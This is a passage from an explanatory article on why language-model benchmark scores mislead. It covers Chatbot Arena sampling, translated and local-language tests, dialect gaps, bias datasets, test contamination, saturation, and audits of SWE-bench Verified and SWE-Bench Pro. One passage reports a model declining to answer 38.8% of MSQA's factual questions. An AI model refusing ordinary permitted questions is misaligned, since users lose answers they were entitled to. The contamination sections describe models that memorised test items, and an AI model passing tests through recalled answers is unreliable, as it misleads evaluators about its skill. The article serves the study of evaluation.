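| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
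| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The extra training taught the model to handle the kind of prompt the site's visitors write, without making it more knowledgeable. In the sum for a score, the sampling bias b becomes larger for developers with more of the site's data. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live site. ArenaHard's rankings usually match the site's closely, but they may not for a model trained on the site's data.

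Many of the prompts are also repeats. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of prompts were duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Renewing the questions didn't make the site fair between models, because some developers had more chances to choose a high score and more data for predicting the next month's prompts.

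### Translated tests and local knowledge

Developers often test a model in other languages by translating English benchmarks. This treats every model alike, but a question about American law still requires knowledge of American law when it is translated into Bengali. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of those that needed cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States.

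The researchers then ranked 14 models in 42 languages. Ranking the models on only the culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 rank changes per language compared with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, while ranking them on only the remaining questions produced 3.4. Culture may not explain the difference. The remaining questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking would be closer to the full ranking whatever their content. The sensitive questions are also fewer, which adds noise, and 55.8% of them come from the humanities, compared with 22.8% of the full set. A model that does well on humanities questions would therefore rank higher on them even if it had no more cultural knowledge than the other models.

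More recent evidence suggests that the effect on rankings is small. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on MMLU translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages and compared the models' rankings on the sensitive questions directly with their rankings on the others. Kendall's tau was between 0.91 and 0.94, so at least 95% of model pairs were in the same order on both sets. Some of that agreement is expected, because the models ranged from very small to very large and a large model usually beats a tiny one on any test.

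Separating the questions in this way can't show what MMLU leaves out. For that, Thellmann and colleagues compared the translated test with seven sets of questions written in the local languages. Five of the comparisons were:

| Local test | Questions | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET | Estonian school exams | 0.88 |
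| NRK-Quiz | Quizzes from Norway's public broadcaster | 0.85 |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 0.51 |

A high correlation might mean only that strong models do well on everything, so the researchers checked whether the translated score helped predict the local score after accounting for a model's size and its reading ability in the language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons, and the evidence was weaker in two. For SwedishFacts, the improvement in prediction was not significant. SwedishFacts is the only test without multiple-choice answers, so either its format or its local content could explain the result.

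Translated MMLU thus predicts reasonably well which model will do better on a Swedish exam, but it is a poor guide to which one knows more about Sweden. These results come from five European languages, and translated tests may work less well for languages with less text online.

Tests written from local sources also show large differences between languages for the same model. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions about the cultures of 11 language groups. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so a model loses points for declining to answer.

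| Model | All languages | French | Indonesian | Thai | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 79.7 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.0 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro-H | 44.3 | 48.0 | 42.6 | 30.9 | 55.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 15.9 points in Indonesian but lost by 41.6 in Thai, which a reader would not expect from the overall scores. Claude's low scores may partly reflect caution, since it declined to answer 38.8% of all the questions, far more than any other model, and gave the fewest wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place is less certain than it looks because Gemini marked all the models' answers, including its own.

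Difficulty is another reason to treat scores on such tests carefully. *CulturALL* (2026) sets practical tasks in 14 languages and 51 regions, and the best model was right 44.48% of the time. The tasks are deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

### Dialects

A test in English can also misrepresent English speakers, because benchmark questions are usually in standard English and many people write differently. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted questions from several tests into other varieties of English. On questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 7 to 20 points lower for MMLU and 5 to 16 points lower for BoolQ.

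Those ranges probably overstate the effect of dialect. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, and a model that guesses again will miss some of those questions in any dialect. The drop was smaller when the researchers counted all the questions, but accuracy was still lower on average.

Artificial dialect can also exaggerate the problem. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested agents that search and act on email, and dialect lowered their results on all three benchmarks. The tests used dialect features at the highest density on record, which the paper describes as a deliberate worst case. Real conversations are better evidence. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes an earlier test, M-MD3, that includes real conversations in US and Indian English. Models were consistently worse at working out a target word in the Indian English conversations.

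It is less clear why models do worse. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that models such as Claude Opus 4.1 often could not tell which variety of English a user was writing, and argues that such a model can't reliably understand the user's request. This doesn't follow, since a person can understand a Nigerian speaker without knowing where the speaker is from. Showing that misidentification causes the errors would require comparing results on the same requests with and without a dialect label.

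### Tests of social bias

Some benchmarks check directly whether a model treats groups of people differently, and their own questions can be a poor sample. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, surveyed these tests and audited them for four faults. The first is that the groups in a test appear in different proportions from those in the population. The survey measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

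D = Σ P_test(a) × ln( P_test(a) / P_population(a) )

The sum runs over all groups a, and D is zero when the proportions match. HolisticBias is a set of about 472,000 sentences that mention people's identities. Its D for race and ethnicity is 0.93, and most of this comes from a category called "other", which makes up 37.3% of the relevant sentences but 2.1% of the US population.

A large D is sometimes justified. WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with gender, gives each of 40 occupations the same number of sentences, although there are far more teachers than tailors. This suits comparisons between occupations, because rare ones would otherwise have too few sentences to give a precise result. A test needs realistic proportions only if its overall score is meant to estimate how often bias occurs in use.

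The audit also contains at least one error. For GAP, a test of whether models can tell whom "he" or "she" refers to, it reports a D of 3.85 against a Wikipedia baseline of 25% female and 75% male pronouns. With two genders and that baseline, D can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. The pronoun shares the survey gives for GAP imply a D of about 0.11.

The second fault is biased labelling. In the survey's example, annotators marked tweets in African American English as offensive nearly twice as often as tweets with similar meaning in standard English. A model that judged both alike would lose points for disagreeing with the answer key. The third fault is that stereotypes in the test's text can give away answers. In GAP, for example, "librarian" appears unusually often with female pronouns and "driver" with male ones. The fourth is bias in the software that scores a model's output, such as a toxicity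 detector that rates text about gay people as more toxic. Biased labels and biased scoring software both add to c, the scoring error in the sum for a score.

A bias test can also become so easy for models that it reveals little about their bias. Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, studied this with BBNLI, a set of about 2,300 pairs of sentences. The first sentence of each pair states a fact, and the second makes a generalisation about a group, such as women or Black people. The model must say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer is always "neither", so bias can show up only in wrong answers. Four models were right about 95% of the time on average, which left few errors to examine.

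The researchers wrote new items in four steps:

- They hid words in the old generalisations and had a language model suggest replacements.
- They kept a new item only if at least one of three test models got it wrong.
- They read the results and removed sentences that made no sense or no longer expressed a social bias.
- They added a matching version of each item with the groups swapped.

This produced 12,860 items, on which average accuracy fell to 57.5%. Part of the fall was inevitable, because the researchers had kept items that models got wrong. But accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 69%, for a fourth model, ALBERT, which was not used in the filtering.

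The original bias score would have missed much of this, because it subtracts errors that go against a stereotype from errors that agree with it. For ALBERT these were 15.7% and 15.4% of all answers, so the score was close to zero. Baldini and colleagues instead compared each item with its swapped version. When a model made the same mistake about both groups, they attributed it to general unreliability. About half of ALBERT's errors were of this kind. In the rest, which made up nearly 15% of its answers, the model treated the two groups differently. ALBERT's total error rate on the old test was about 4%.

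The old test had therefore stopped revealing differences that still existed. The new items are a selection of hard cases, so they don't show how common those differences are in real use. Later chatbot models gave biased answers to between 3% and 7% of the new items, but the rate was much higher on some topics. Merlinite gave biased answers to 28.7% of items linking Black people with drugs under one wording of the instructions, and to 8.9% under another.

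### When the two kinds of fairness conflict

Giving every model the same questions makes the models easier to compare, but the ranking can be wrong for some users. GPT-5.5 scored higher overall than Claude Opus 4.7 on the same MSQA questions. But by their Indonesian and Thai scores, Claude Opus 4.7 would be the better choice for a company whose users write only in those two languages if more than about 72% of them write in Indonesian.

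Questions from local sources represent each community better, but they make languages harder to compare. MSQA's Japanese questions are harder than its Thai ones, so a model's lower score in Japanese doesn't prove that it serves Japanese speakers worse. Translated questions partly avoid this problem, but they cover the same, mostly Western, subjects in every language.

Improving the mix of languages over time can also make a ranking less fair to older models. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Meanwhile, the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models that Singh and colleagues tracked, but had officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that was good at Russian but was dropped early would keep a score based mainly on English prompts. This affected open models more often, since the site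 had dropped 88% to 89% of them, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

Publishing a separate score for each language would let readers apply their own weights, as long as the test has enough questions in each. MSQA has between 80 and 95 questions for nine of its 11 language groups. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval for one of those languages would extend 10 or 11 points on either side.

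## What happens to a fixed test after it is published

Once a benchmark is public, the people who build models can read it too, and its scores start to change meaning. Four different things can happen, and writers often call all of them contamination:

- Test items leak into training data, which is contamination in the strict sense.
- Developers train models on tasks like those in the test, without using its items.
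- Developers try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on the test.
- The test saturates, meaning that the best models score near its ceiling and it can no longer tell them apart.

Leaks add to e, the inflation from exposure, in the sum for a score. Training on similar tasks adds to b, because it helps a model more on the builders' pool than on the rest of the target population. Choosing the version of a model with the highest score turns some of the noise, ε, into a gain for whoever tries the most versions. Saturation need not make any score wrong, but it leaves gaps between the top models that are smaller than the measurement errors.

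### Leaked items

Questions from a public test can get into training data in several ways. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) list copies of the test's files that web crawlers pick up, blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the questions, and sets of practice questions used for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples). Some developers may also include test questions on purpose.

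The effect on a score depends on how many items the model has memorised and how many of those it would otherwise have missed. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% and it has memorised a random 20% of the items. It gets all the memorised items right and 60% of the other 80%, so it scores 20 + 48 = 68%. For a true accuracy p and a memorised share m,

score = m + (1 − m)p

and the gain is m(1 − p). Memorising 20% of the items therefore adds 8 points to the score of a 60% model but only 1 point to that of a 95% model. If the memorised items are not a random selection, the 60% model could gain nothing, because it would have solved them all anyway, or as much as 20 points, because it would have missed them all.

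Memorising a random share m removes that share of a model's errors. If every model has memorised the same share, the gaps between them shrink but their order stays the same. The order can change when the shares differ, as in this example with model A at 60% and model B at 66%:

| Memorised by A | Memorised by B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
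| 20% | 10% | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| 20% | 0% | 68.0% | 66.0% |

A overtakes B only if B has memorised less than about 6% of the items.

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so it is hard to find out how much their models have memorised. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. This shows only that a model could have trained on those questions. They also estimate that leaks add about 4 points to MMLU accuracy, but they calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the flagged share and by a fixed 0.4, so it doesn't measure any model's behaviour. In another experiment, they hid one word of each question and asked six models to fill it in. GPT-4o restored the exact word 62.1% of the time. They treat this as a sign of memorisation, but a model can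 often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

A single leaked copy may also have little effect on scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest model in the experiment had only 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so today's leading models may need far fewer than 100 copies to show a similar rise.

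The most direct way to measure inflation is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones in number of steps and size of answers. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new test was no harder for people.

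Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The researchers think it more likely that strong models had learned to solve such problems in general. That is plausible, but a model that can solve 95% of the problems without having seen them can gain at most 5 points by memorising the whole test. A small drop therefore doesn't show that a strong model had never seen the published problems.

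Leaks also explain only part of the drops. If memorization had caused them all, the models that assigned the highest probability to GSM8K's exact text should have had the largest drops, but the rank correlation between that probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data include a few GSM8K items, showed almost no drop. Two other causes the paper suggests are training on data that resemble the test and choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

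### Training on similar tasks

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied the effects of developers preparing models for the kind of task in a test. A developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark results. The paper describes this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than as cheating.

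The researchers compared 56 open models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the two groups differed by about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on plenty of similar material.

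The researchers checked whether leaked items could explain the newer models' lead by changing the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). The standard method counts the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no clear lead when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared under the continuation method, so they were better at multiple choice but had no clear advantage in knowledge.

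Whether that makes a comparison unfair depends on the target population. A model's skill at multiple choice is useful to someone who needs multiple-choice questions answered, but it biases a score meant to represent knowledge. It can also change which models seem best. On the ordinary scores, the Qwen 1.5 family was well ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia did no better than guessing. After the models had equal practice, no family was better than the others for the same amount of computing.

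*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. On the ordinary scores, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average (Kendall's tau of 0.52). When every model was first trained on each benchmark's own training questions, the average rose to about 88% (tau of 0.76). Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from how well each model's earlier training had prepared it for each test.

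Equal practice measures how good a model can become, which matters to a company that plans to fine-tune it. Someone who will use the model without fine-tuning needs the ordinary score, and the paper recommends equal practice only as a complement to it. The method also requires a training set for every task and the means to fine-tune every model, so it is of little use to outsiders comparing commercial chatbots. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Leading models are closer to one another in ability, so their rankings might not agree as well across tests.

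### Choosing models by the same score

A developer can also raise a score without training on the test or on similar tasks, by picking the version of a model that happens to score highest, as developers could with private variants on Chatbot Arena. On a fixed test, the gain from luck shrinks as the number of items grows. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 500 items, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the part of the noise that differs between versions has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the best of the ten will score about 2 points too high on average. With 10,000 items, the excess would be only about 0.4 points.

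Researchers worried about this long before chatbots, because the models in thousands of image recognition papers had been tuned on the same few test sets. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of two of these tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, drawing images from the original sources and repeating the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet.

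The paper divides each drop into three parts. The adaptivity gap is what a model gains from researchers' repeated tuning on the old test. The distribution gap is the difference in difficulty between the two pools of images. The third part is sampling noise, which was too small to explain the drops, since the 95% intervals on the new tests extended only about 1 point either way.

To separate the other two parts, the researchers compared older models with newer ones. The newer models lost less accuracy, whereas they should have lost more if tuning had caused the drops, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the oldest methods fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet. The researchers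 also recovered the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their new images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that a decade of tuning had done little damage.

The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images. Most of the lower-ranked models listed in the paper moved by no more than one place.

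This is good evidence that repeated selection does less harm than people feared, at least on large tests. It doesn't settle the question for language models, because many of their tests have a few hundred items, so chance affects the results more, and because the models are trained on data from the internet, where the tests are published.

### Saturation

Even a test with no leaks stops being useful for comparing models once they all do about equally well on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. If the top models are tied at a much lower level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and scores may separate again as models improve.

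Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n items:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. The formula for SE divides by √n instead of the usual n, which keeps a few very large tests from dominating the results but also makes the error bars much wider. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 1,000 items, SE is 6.0 points and the index is 0.89, which the paper classes as high saturation. With the usual n, SE would be 1.1 points and the index 0.03, which is low.

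Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. These counts depend heavily on the choice of √n. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the study is better evidence for the ranking than for the counts.

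A test's age and size best predicted saturation. Of the tests less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent factors in a regression that included the tests' other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula for the index. If the test in the example had 10,000 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.89 to 0.70. The lower index is still meaningful, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

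Private tests were no less saturated than public ones. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 60 tests were private, and one more or one fewer saturated test would change their saturated share by 25 percentage points. Privacy also protects against leaks, but a test can saturate without leaking if models become good at the task. The 14 tests built from templates did not differ significantly in saturation from the other 46. Tests that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age.

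Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be a good sign. If a test is sound and every leading model scores near 100%, the models may have mastered the task. If they all stop at around 80%, the remaining questions may be too hard for them or may be flawed. To find out, someone has to examine the failures one by one.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI did this in 2026 for the most widely quoted test of programming. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. The project's own tests, which are hidden from the model, then decide whether the fix is correct. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the change, while others check that everything else still works.

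Some of the tasks were unfair from the start, because their tests required details that the report didn't mention. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores climbed quickly at first, but later the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why progress had slowed.

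The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. The true share for the whole benchmark may be higher, because the audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved more reliably, and a test that is easy to pass can also be faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark from a research organisation that runs it independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels it "Flawed".

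The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that reject correct solutions over unspecified details. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails at once. Another 18.8% had tests that check for behaviour the task does not describe. For example, the tests for one fix to the mathematics library SymPy cover three separate problems, although the task describes only one. A further 5.1% had other faults.

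Exposure to the real fix gives a model the details these tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One required the parameter `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

To see whether other companies' models had similar knowledge, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and a further check excluded cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced some original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. Gemini gave the full fix for a fault in Django's username checks when given only the task's identifying number.

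These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't report how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives an estimate. Researchers gave models a task's number and a few facts about the problem, without the code, and asked what they remembered. Every model tested showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

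The 65% probably overstates memorising, because it includes tasks where the model only named the right files or functions, which someone who knows a project well can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that allows for such guessing by comparing SWE-bench with files from elsewhere. Models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for the other files. Much of what looks like memory may therefore be general knowledge or good guessing, but the difference suggests that the models knew the benchmark's projects unusually well.

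The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives an idea of how much exposure could matter, though GPT-5.2's score was not necessarily 6.2 points above its real ability. An honest programmer would fail many of those tasks despite writing a correct fix, so the faulty tests make an unexposed model's score too low. This scoring error, the term c in the sum for a score, is negative for every model, and exposure brings it closer to zero for models that remember what the tests require. The faulty tasks therefore separate models by what they remember as well as by how well they program. The best scores were near 81%, and about 16% of the tasks were nearly impossible to pass fairly, so the benchmark had little left to measure among the top models except what they remembered.

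OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested using SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. When OpenAI questioned models about that test, it found fewer and milder signs that they had been exposed to it.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the audit to July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark, made five months earlier.

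An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and also had five engineers judge each task separately.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed in detail | 138 | 286 |
| Judged faulty | about 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
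| Share of all tasks | 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The reviewers found four kinds of fault. Some tests required unstated details, some prompts left out requirements that the model could not reasonably have guessed, and some prompts were misleading. Other tests checked too little, which favoured the model by passing incomplete fixes.

A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a test with so many broken tasks. The best model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. Only 531 are sound by the agents' count, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests check too little, but there are only about 30 of these by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The model must therefore also have passed some tasks whose faults should have made them harder,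 at least 26 by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers'.

Memorisation is one possible explanation. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI added a footnote about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score when it released the model in April 2026, and that Anthropic attached a similar note to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. But a faulty task may be harder without being impossible. For example, a skilled model may correctly guess an unstated function name by following the project's usual style. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% could therefore combine real progress, exposure to the tasks and practice on similar ones, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

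Outsiders can't work it out either, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in the two audits. If it had, anyone could rescore the models on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with this kind of record, along with a second score for any part of the test known to be cleaner.

OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the tasks' origin. Programmers wrote the problem reports and tests to work with one another, often after long discussions, and not as an exam. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for models. Others, such as the builders of SWE-rebench, keep collecting newer tasks from GitHub. This helps with leaks, but the tests were still written for another purpose.

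### When exposure changes the ranking

A test can still rank models correctly after a good deal of this damage. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both studies of equal practice, argues that accuracy figures seldom carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that rankings often do. He cites evidence from new versions of old tests and from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as different from ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the important models of the ImageNet period on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

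The best evidence of this kind for language models comes from *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), which studies 47 public models and separates contamination that raises all models' scores alike from contamination that favours some models over others. The researchers tested their method on 74 models with known exposure, some fine-tuned on the original test items, some on paraphrases and some only on legitimate training questions. Among the public models, contamination mostly raised all scores alike and rarely changed the order, and the method could detect the exceptions.

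The GSM1k results are fairly consistent with this. Scores dropped by anywhere from almost nothing to 8 points, which could change the order of models whose old scores were within about 8 points of each other, but hardly any others. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as reliable as those of image classifiers. The image classifiers had all learned from the same training set, so none was better prepared for the test. Language models learn from different and mostly secret collections of text, and a worse model can rank higher because it was trained more for the test. He also warns about leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking, because adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking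 To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the interviewer describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

Exposure can differ widely among recent coding models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests whether models can build entire programs from a specification, and each task is based on a public GitHub project. The researchers divided each model's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens (words and symbols) and measured what share of these also appeared in the original project. The share was more than half on 24 to 30 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but on no tasks for eight other models. This suggests that the three Claude models remembered the projects much better than the other eight, although the overlap alone doesn't show how many points they gained from remembering them.

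These findings are compatible, because the study of 47 models describes a whole leaderboard, where many pairs of models are far apart. Exposure raises scores without changing the order when models have had about the same amount of it, or when their true abilities differ by more than their gains from exposure do. It can change the order when models have had different amounts of exposure and their abilities are close, which is usually the case for a buyer choosing between the two or three best models. On SWE-bench Verified, a lead of 3 points is 15 tasks, about half the number of nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

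## Using questions the models have not seen

Builders can renew a test by taking questions from recent sources or drawing them from a private bank. Both methods aim to reduce e, the inflation from exposure, to zero. They do little about the sampling bias b, because the questions still come from whatever sources the builders can find.

### Turning new material into a test

Using recent material requires a source that keeps producing questions whose answers a program can check. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses programming contests, and had collected 511 problems by May 2024, nearly all from the websites AtCoder and LeetCode. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics competitions. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) uses problem reports on GitHub, like those in SWE-bench. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024)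 combines sources including competition problems, newspaper articles, film plots and public datasets.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ArxivRoll, which makes multiple-choice questions from new papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill gaps, or pick the passage that comes next. The correct answers come from the original text, so nobody has to write them.

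Each question then needs a date. Jain and colleagues use the date of the contest and count only problems from after a model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. When several models must answer the same questions, only those from after the latest cutoff can be used. To compare other models fairly with the DeepSeek models, which came out in September 2023, Jain and colleagues dropped every problem from before that month, which left 349 of the 511.

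Filtering removes many more. Badertdinov and colleagues started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) and kept the roughly 153,400 that fixed a reported problem in a Python project, changed its tests and met a few other conditions. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. This left 21,336 tasks, from which they chose 294 for the first version of the benchmark. The tasks therefore represent Python projects that a program can install by itself, and any difference between those and other software adds to b.

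The builders also have to check the answers. In SWE-rebench, at least one of the project's tests must fail before the real fix is applied, and those tests must all pass afterwards. This proves that the task has a solution, but the description can still omit details that the tests require, a fault OpenAI often found in SWE-bench Verified. Because reading thousands of tasks by hand would be too slow, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to imitate human judgements. On 413 held-out examples, the model correctly judged whether the description was clear 79% of the time and whether the tests were sound 67% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have been right 80% and 56% of the time, respectively, so the model adds little to the check on clarity. In February 2026 the maintainers began supplying, for some tasks, the names of the functions that the tests call, which removes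 one common cause of unfair failures.

Marking errors matter more when a test is short. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one wrong answer in the key can change a score by more than 3 percentage points. MathArena uses a program to compare each final answer with the key and a language model as a second check, and people inspect any disagreement. For competitions that require proofs, two human experts grade each proof.

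Finally, the builders need a rule for replacing old questions:

| Test | When new questions arrive | What happens to the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | About a sixth of the test at each update, planned monthly | The oldest and easiest tasks go first |
| LiveCodeBench | After each contest | They stay, but don't count for models with later cutoffs |
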